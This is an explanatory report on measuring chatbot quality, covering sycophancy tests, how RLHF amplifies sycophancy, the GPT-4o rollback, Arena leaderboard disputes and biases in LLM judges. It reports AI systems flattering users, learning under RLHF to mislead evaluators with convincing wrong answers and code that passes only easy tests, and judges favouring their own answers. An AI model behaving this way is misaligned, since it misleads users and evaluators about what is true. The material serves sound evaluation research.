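The second test is to add a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to a factual question and see whether the answer changes. Since any extra text might affect the answer, the evaluator should also add an unemotional sentence of similar length to some questions. As in the pressure tests, the evaluator should also repeat some questions with nothing added.

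To compare a new version of a system with an old one, the evaluator needs both versions' error rates with and without the emotional sentence. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user was sad, so sadness widened the gap by 4.5 points. Combining the emotional sentence with a wrong opinion is worth testing too, because real users often express both.

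Graders should score factual accuracy separately from tone. A chatbot can reasonably be gentler with someone who is upset, as long as the facts it gives, such as a drug dose or a date, stay the same.

Researchers at Penn State and MIT found that long conversations and stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to mirror that user's views, so short tests may underestimate the problem. Some paired questions should follow a realistic conversation or include a user profile, with only the user's opinion differing within each pair.

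These tests measure what the system does. To also learn whether people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, an evaluator needs to ask for their opinions before showing them an answer. The evaluator can then compare ratings of correct answers that contradict the user with ratings of wrong answers that agree with the user, to see how much approval a system would lose by correcting people.

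## Training and selecting systems on user approval

If raters slightly prefer flattering answers, a report based on their ratings will be slightly wrong. The bias can do much more damage when a developer uses the ratings to build the next version of a system, because the developer keeps whatever raises the score, including errors that raters miss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

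Developers train models to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. They also collect ratings of several versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. Both practices can reinforce raters' biases, but when developers select by score, part of the winning version's lead is also usually due to chance.

### How a small bias grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens in an idealized form of RLHF. Training changes the chance of each possible answer in proportion to its reward, the score that the reward model gives it:

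New chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

The number β represents how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters slightly favour agreement, choosing it over correction in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β.

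| β | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' bias is 55% in every row. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, a β of 10 would raise that to just 0.7%, so a model that almost always gave the correct answer before training would change much less.

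The example gives every agreeing answer the same reward. Real rewards vary, and if a few agreeing answers get very high rewards, heavy training can make the system more likely to agree with users, even if answers that correct them get higher rewards on average.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's wrong opinion. They added such opinions to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

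They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. Optimization strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, so it can make a model more honest when the reward is right. Before training on a reward, a developer needs to know how it scores answers that agree with mistaken users.

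### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A model can please raters through sycophancy, but it might also learn to make its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In one task, reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, so few people could have read more than a fraction of one in that time. In the other task, programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from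 before or after RLHF.

The researchers used 250 questions for each task. For reading, they tried rewards from two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

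| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed, and even fell by 1.8 points with the reward from Arena votes. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, so the trained model's arguments misled people. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

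Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied more on testing than on reading the code. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to see. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less.

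As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the answer key and the full set of programming tests. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each, and people with more time would have caught more errors. No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with newer models or found a contrary result in the same kind of experiment. Results from Shapira and colleagues support part of the explanation, but they cover what models and reward models do, not whether people can still spot the errors. The original experiment therefore shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often it does so in current chatbots.

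### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case that soon followed in a real product. It involved an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI already trained its models with several rewards for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed the company's written rules, and that users liked. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

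Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

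The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A better score could mean that the model had become more useful or that it had become better at pleasing people. The ratings also come from the users the model is agreeing with. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, because people who share a misconception will reward answers that repeat it.

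The paired-opinion test described in the previous section would probably have caught the problem if OpenAI had run it on both the old and new versions before release. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain. The company calls it an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving hands-on testing more weight, and blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good.

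OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports published with new models, cover some related behaviour. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, has sections on hallucinations, health and deception. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) looks for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, which is directly relevant to the concern that models learn to please their graders. But the emotional reliance test is no substitute for a test of sycophancy, because it checks for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. A chatbot could pass it and still agree with a user who has the date of a treaty wrong.

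### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Selection can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer makes five versions of a chatbot, each with a true rating of 1,400. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so the measured scores vary by chance: 1,385, 1,392, 1,398, 1,407 and 1,418. Their average is 1,400, but if the developer publishes only the highest-scoring version, the public sees 1,418. With a new set of votes, the same version would be expected to score about 1,400.

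If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of this bonus depends on the number of versions and the standard error of each rating, which is 10 points here.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected bonus from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Usually the versions also differ in how much people really like them. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the standard error is still 10. The highest-scoring of ten versions will be about 49 points above the average version, with about 44 points due to real differences in preference and five due to luck. More votes would remove the luck but not the 44 points, even if voters like that version because it is longer or more flattering.

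### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on Arena. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" rather than the one people could download, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of this version's battles, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the version dropped to fifth.

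After a version of Meta's Maverick ranked second, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many of the models in between had similar ratings, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in votes. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded the lower-ranked version.

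Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed early complaints about quality on initial problems with the software running the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had barely been involved in the company's language models since the first Llama.

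Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. So the episode is better evidence that a developer can tune a chat model to win votes than that the underlying model was weak.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private variants between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Developers could see each variant's score and didn't have to publish the results. The researchers argued that this let a few companies pick their luckiest or best-tuned variant, while others entered a single model and had to accept its score.

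To show that luck alone could change a model's score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the researchers also found large gains from testing many variants, but they report the size inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

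Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

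Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* require variants that differ in quality. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that real differences are not a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

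That argument holds only if the variant that wins the most votes is the best one. The Decoder quotes Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is fair if the goal is a chatbot people like. But repeated testing would also help a developer find the variant whose errors voters are least likely to notice, and Arena's votes alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

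Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*.

They also disagree about whether private testing gives companies useful training data. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers found little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

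The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither, but if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from 2025 marked the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a similar label to any released model that Arena first tested anonymously. Developers who offer a model on Arena before its release must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

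The rule about identical models addresses the Maverick case. New votes reduce the bonus from luck, but about half of it will remain if Arena combines them with an equal number of old votes. Neither rule stops a developer from testing many variants and releasing the one that best suits voters' tastes.

### Other rewards besides approval

Developers don't train on approval alone, so these cases may make the problem look worse than it usually is. A reward for being correct can outweigh a reward for being liked. Suppose a correct but unwelcome answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. The correct answer gets the higher total as long as approval has less than two-thirds of the weight. If the developer then adds another approval signal that raises approval's total weight above two-thirds, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI describes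 something similar happening in the GPT-4o update, though it hasn't published the reward weights.

Rewards that a computer can verify, such as those given when a program passes its tests or a proof passes a proof checker, remove the risk of fooling raters, but they work only if the check is thorough. Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward for programming, and their model learned to write incorrect programs that passed two easy tests. Training on the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, avoided most of the harm.

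Verifiable rewards are also of little use for questions such as whether to confront a friend. If a checker gives two answers the same score for correctness, user approval can determine which gets the higher total reward, even if its weight is small. A model trained this way could be excellent at mathematics and still be sycophantic when users ask about quarrels.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which would be 0.2 in the example with 55% of raters, equal to the gap in reward. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training might teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses.

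For advice, it may be better to ask for approval later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes training on feedback given in simulated hindsight, after raters see a simulation of how a decision might turn out. For example, someone who liked being told to quit their job might rate that advice lower after seeing that they could struggle to pay their bills over the next six months.

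## Correcting preference scores for style and factual errors

After collecting votes, an evaluator can still change how they are converted into a score. One option is to estimate ratings as if all answers had the same length and formatting. Another is to check the facts in the answers and combine the results with the votes. An evaluator can also replace the voters with a language model and tell it to judge correctness.

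### Holding length and formatting equal

Style control adds features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for the ranking now called Arena. The ordinary model predicts each vote from the two systems' strengths. The style-controlled version also uses differences between the two answers:

P(X beats Y) = σ(β_X − β_Y + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β is the logarithm of a system's strength, and z is the standardized difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature predicts votes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability. All β and γ values are estimated together, and the β values give the adjusted ranking.

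LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as a small difference (0.02) and 40 against 20 as a large one (0.33).

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Since e^0.249 is 1.28, an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance against an otherwise equal opponent. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers usually contain more lists, so the estimate for either feature depends on whether the other is included.

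The adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Other rankings now use similar methods. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), an earlier version of the idea, corrected an automated benchmark for response length, which brought its ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Chatbot Arena ranked models by human votes and had no style control at the time, so the corrected benchmark agreed better with voters but did not necessarily measure factual correctness better.

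Style control would shrink Assistant B's lead but not eliminate it. B won 62% of the votes when voters noticed some errors, which corresponds to a gap in β of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. Suppose B's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than A's, and length has the coefficient that LMSYS found. Length then accounts for 0.25 of the gap, and the remaining 0.24 corresponds to a win rate of 56%. The correction would be just as large if all of B's answers were right, because the formula doesn't measure correctness.

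### What happened to a French ranking

The French government runs an arena, Compar:IA, where people compare anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a winner, with 116 models in the main analysis. They added features to their statistical model in stages, which shows how much the estimate for bold text depends on the other features included.

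| Features in the model | Increase in odds of winning per standard deviation more bold text |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% |
| Bold text and four other kinds of formatting | 19.0% |
| All formatting, length and language | 11.0% |

An 11% increase in odds would raise an answer's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 53%. In the same joint model, length raised the odds by 8.3% and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so it wasn't just a proxy for it.

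The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Small effects on individual votes can probably move a model this far because many ratings are close together, and a model that always uses heavy formatting gets the same advantage in nearly every battle.

Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717, which fell to 0.703 with the formatting adjustment and to 0.635 with the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on each of seven benchmarks, although each difference could have been due to chance.

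The study therefore gives no evidence that adjusted rankings track capability better, and each benchmark covered too few of the models (10 to 38) to show that they track it worse. The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether everyday answers are true, because several measure hard science, mathematics or programming.

On Compar:IA's live site, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because it better fits what they already thought of the models. The Epoch comparison can't be used to check these two changes, since it included neither model.

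### Why controlling for length can remove real quality

Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is complete, not how long it is. A user asks how to reset a router. One answer lists all six steps, and the other leaves out two and doesn't work. The complete answer wins, and it is also longer.

Voters may prefer longer answers because they include steps that shorter ones omit. Over thousands of such votes, length predicts winning, so its coefficient is positive. The model has no measure of completeness, so length stands in for it. Style control then lowers the rating of every system that writes long answers, and the correction for a given length is the same whether the extra text is necessary steps or padding.

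LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that written-out reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The Compar:IA data have the same ambiguity. Models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which could mean that voters prefer formatted answers or that better models also organize their answers better.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly showing voters the same answer with or without formatting. It should include longer conversations, since an extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds by 15.8% after a single exchange but only 3.1% after several. The effect may be smaller because voters who have seen more of a model rely less on its layout, or because people who keep talking differ from those who don't.

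Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together until someone runs that experiment. Comparing the two shows how much a model's rank depends on presentation, but not which rank is correct.

### Adding checked facts to the votes

People worry about style mainly because it can hide errors. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that looks for the errors directly, using claim-level checking:

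1. Take a random sample of battles.
2. Extract the claims that someone could check on the web.
3. Have AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
4. Average the probabilities for each answer.
5. Turn the difference between the two averages into a factual result between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie.
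6. Find the ratings that best predict the votes and the factual results together.

For the fifth step, the calculation has this form:

Factual result for X = σ((average for X − average for Y) / T)

T determines how much a small difference counts. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get a result of 0.82 against one averaging 0.80. Arena chooses T so that the factual results vary as much as the human votes do.

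The last step uses what Arena calls a composite Bradley–Terry model. A loss measures how badly a set of ratings predicts the results, and the computer looks for the ratings with the smallest total:

Total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on facts

Arena also adds a small penalty for extreme ratings. The weight w is 0.25 by default, so votes count for 75%. The ordinary ranking is the default, so readers have to switch the factuality ranking on.

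Arena needs special rules for answers without checkable claims, which include many abstentions.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | The more truthful answer wins, by a margin that depends on the difference |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | None, so only the vote counts |

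An abstention therefore never loses on facts. A program that always replied "I don't know" would tie with Assistant B on B's 150 right answers and beat it on the 50 wrong ones, for a factual share of 62.5%. Arena relies on voters to vote against such replies. If the program won 5% of the votes, its combined share at the default weight would be only 19%.

### What two million claims showed

Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles between models with web search. It judged 87% of the claims true in text battles and 89% in search battles. But search answers contained nearly ten claims on average, against five for text answers, so they also contained more false claims, about one per search answer compared with two for every three text answers.

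Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's preference score and its factuality score, so the most popular model may be far from the most factual. Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. All of these companies have released newer models since July, so the method will stay useful longer than these rankings.

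Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful. Like precision, the average does not account for how many claims an answer makes or how much each matters.

The checking agents can also be wrong, especially where information on the web is wrong. In about a quarter of text battles, neither answer makes a checkable claim, so for those conversations the ranking still depends entirely on votes.

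### How much weight would put Assistant A first?

A simplified version of Arena's method shows what the weight does. Each question produces a win, tie or loss on facts, and each loss function is an average over the same 200 questions. Suppose A abstains on 20 questions, of which B gets 10 right and 10 wrong.

| A's answer | B's answer | Questions | Factual result | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
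| Right | Right | 130 | Tie | 65 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | A wins | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | B wins | 10 |
| Abstains | Right | 10 | Tie | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Tie | 5 |
| Abstains | Wrong | 10 | A wins | 0 |
| All questions | | 200 | | 85 |

B gets 85 of 200 points, or 42.5%. With only two systems, the ratings that minimize the total loss give B a win rate equal to the weighted average of its two shares:

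B's combined share = (1 − w) × 62% + w × 42.5%

| Weight on facts | B's combined share | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | B, by 85 rating points |
| 0.25 | 57% | B, by 50 points |
| 0.50 | 52% | B, by 16 points |
| 0.62 | 50% | Practically tied |
| 1 | 42.5% | A, by 53 points |

A leads only if factuality's weight is above about 62%. At 25%, B still leads comfortably despite giving 2.5 times as many wrong answers as A, although Arena expects that weight to make it nearly impossible for unfactual models to come first. The result depends on B's lead in the votes. If B had won only 52% of them, a 25% weight would have put A just in front. Top models on a real leaderboard often have similar ratings, so factuality could easily change their order.

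The example probably understates the effect of facts in Arena's actual calculation, because three-quarters of the example's factual results are ties. With Arena's choice of T, the factual results are as spread out as the votes.

At a weight of 0.25, gaining one percentage point of the votes makes up for losing three points on facts. The right weight, like the right penalty for a wrong answer, depends on how much harm an error does, so no experiment can determine it. Arena defends its choice by arguing that people would prefer a short, entirely true answer to a very helpful one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. That is a value judgement, and some users will disagree with it. They can't currently change the weight on the leaderboard, although Arena has published charts of how scores vary with it.

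### When a language model does the judging

Checking facts takes people several minutes per battle, so many developers use a language model (an LLM judge) to compare answers instead. This avoids human fatigue, but the judge can have stronger biases than the people it replaces.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality. To study sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to make it more agreeable, then rewrote that version to remove the agreement. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should have affected them similarly.

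Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people favoured it in about 50%. The judges also differed considerably from people on length and vagueness.

The comparison may slightly overstate how much more the judges favour sycophantic answers than people do, because the people were reading opinions attributed to someone else. Research on agreement suggests they might have liked the sycophantic answers more if the opinions had been their own. But this doesn't help an evaluator who wants a neutral judge. The judges are now old, and a newer one could be more or less biased. Four reward models in the same study favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, so the bias isn't inevitable.

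Formatting can also change verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The average reversal rate across five presentation features was 28.6%.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

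Arena (2026) reported in September that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias on medical questions. Eight models answered the questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, and neither answer quality nor answer order explained it.

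A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Most of the stronger judges' self-preference was justified, but the bias was worse when their own answers were wrong, which is when impartiality matters most.

When the correct answers aren't known, an evaluator can estimate a judge's self-preference by comparing its choices with those of people and other judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does this with two subtractions. Suppose a judge picks answers from a related model in 60% of pairs and people pick them in 50%, a difference of ten points. If unrelated judges pick those answers in 54% of pairs, four of the ten points probably reflect preferences that LLM judges share, such as for longer answers, and the other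 six are self-preference.

### Seeing the difference and caring about it

Two judges might choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is more accurate, or because one gives accuracy more weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these differences in perception and prioritization in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy.

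When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how judges weight the attributes. One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

Despite that high average, judges who chose different winners often disagreed about correctness, which is a problem for measuring it. They agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of cases, and on which had the more correct final answer in 66.0%. Random choices would agree about half the time. The comparison excluded verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped, so the judges disagreed even when each was consistent.

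Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Average agreement with labels the method hadn't seen rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. About 256 labels from each dataset were enough to gain several percentage points. But most of the datasets used human or AI preferences as labels, so better agreement often meant imitating those preferences more closely. Reweighting also can't improve the comparisons themselves, so if a judge can't tell which answer is true, giving more weight to its accuracy comparisons may just add noise.

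### Testing a judge on known errors

Before using a judge to measure correctness, an evaluator should test whether it picks the right answer when the wrong one has a more appealing style. Agreement with human votes isn't enough, because a judge could agree with voters by making the same mistakes. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues test judges against both human votes, using 16,038 pairs, and verifiable correctness, using a separate set of 81,760 answers.

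An evaluator can build a smaller test for a particular use:

1. Collect 100 questions from real users and write a correct answer to each, checked against a source.
2. Make a copy of each answer and change one fact, such as a date or a dose. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, used deliberately flawed answers in this way to test crowdworkers, experts and language models.
3. Write a plain and a polished version of both answers, without adding or removing any claims.
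4. Show the judge each pair in both orders. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance lists sensitivity to order among judges' common faults.
5. Report how often the judge picks the right answer for each combination of styles, and how often swapping the order changes its verdict.

Here is what a judge might score.

| Pair | Judge picks the right answer |
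|---|---|
| Both answers in the same style | 92% |
| Right answer more polished | 97% |
| Wrong answer more polished | 68% |

The judge's average accuracy is 86%, but polish on the wrong answer lowers its accuracy by 24 points. This matters for Assistants A and B because B's answers are the polished ones. On the 30 questions that only A gets right, the judge would pick A about 20 times. On the 20 that only B gets right, it would pick B about 19 times. B would win about 29 of these 50 comparisons, or 58%, although a perfect judge would give it only 20. The judge would therefore rank the less accurate assistant first, despite being right in about 80% of these comparisons.

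The same test can include wrong answers that agree with the user, and wrong answers written by the judge's own model. The errors should also be as hard to spot as those in real answers, because a judge that catches an obviously false date may still miss a subtle mistake in reasoning. On JudgeBench-Pro, a deliberately difficult test from *BiasScope*, even powerful judges were wrong more than half the time.

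Some of the pairs can come from real answers. *DSArena* (2026) collects votes on data analysis reports and looks separately at comparisons where one report has better figures and the other is more correct. Three LLM judges identify these comparisons, so an evaluator who wants to test such judges needs a person or an answer key to determine which report is correct.

### One score, a minimum standard or separate scores

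Once an evaluator has reliable measures of both preference and correctness, there are several ways to present them.

| Method | Result for Assistants A and B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, with 25% on facts | B leads with 57% | Popularity can make up for errors |
| Minimum standard, with at most 15% wrong answers | A passes with 10% and B fails with 25% | The limit is arbitrary |
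| Separate scores | A has 80% accuracy, 10% wrong answers and 38% of votes; B has 75%, 25% and 62% | Readers must decide what matters |

A weighted score produces a complete ranking, which is convenient for a leaderboard with a hundred models. But a score of 57% could describe a popular system that makes many errors or a less popular one that makes few. Developers can also raise the score by making answers more appealing, which may be easier than making them more accurate.

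With a minimum standard, a system has to be accurate enough before its popularity counts. This suits medical or legal uses, where a pleasant manner can't compensate for a dangerous mistake. However, the ranking depends on the standard chosen. If it were at least 70% accuracy instead of at most 15% wrong answers, both assistants would pass and B would come first. A limit on wrong answers also needs a minimum number of right ones, or a system that always abstained would pass. With 200 questions, an error rate near 15% has a margin of error of about five points, so a system at 14% might pass and another at 16% fail by chance.

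Separate scores need neither a weight nor a limit. A hospital can ignore the preference votes, while someone choosing a chatbot to suggest films can look mainly at them. For most purposes, separate scores are the best default, with a minimum standard added where errors could hurt someone. But a developer can quote whichever score looks best, so the evaluator should publish them all in one table, with the raw win rate next to the style-controlled one.
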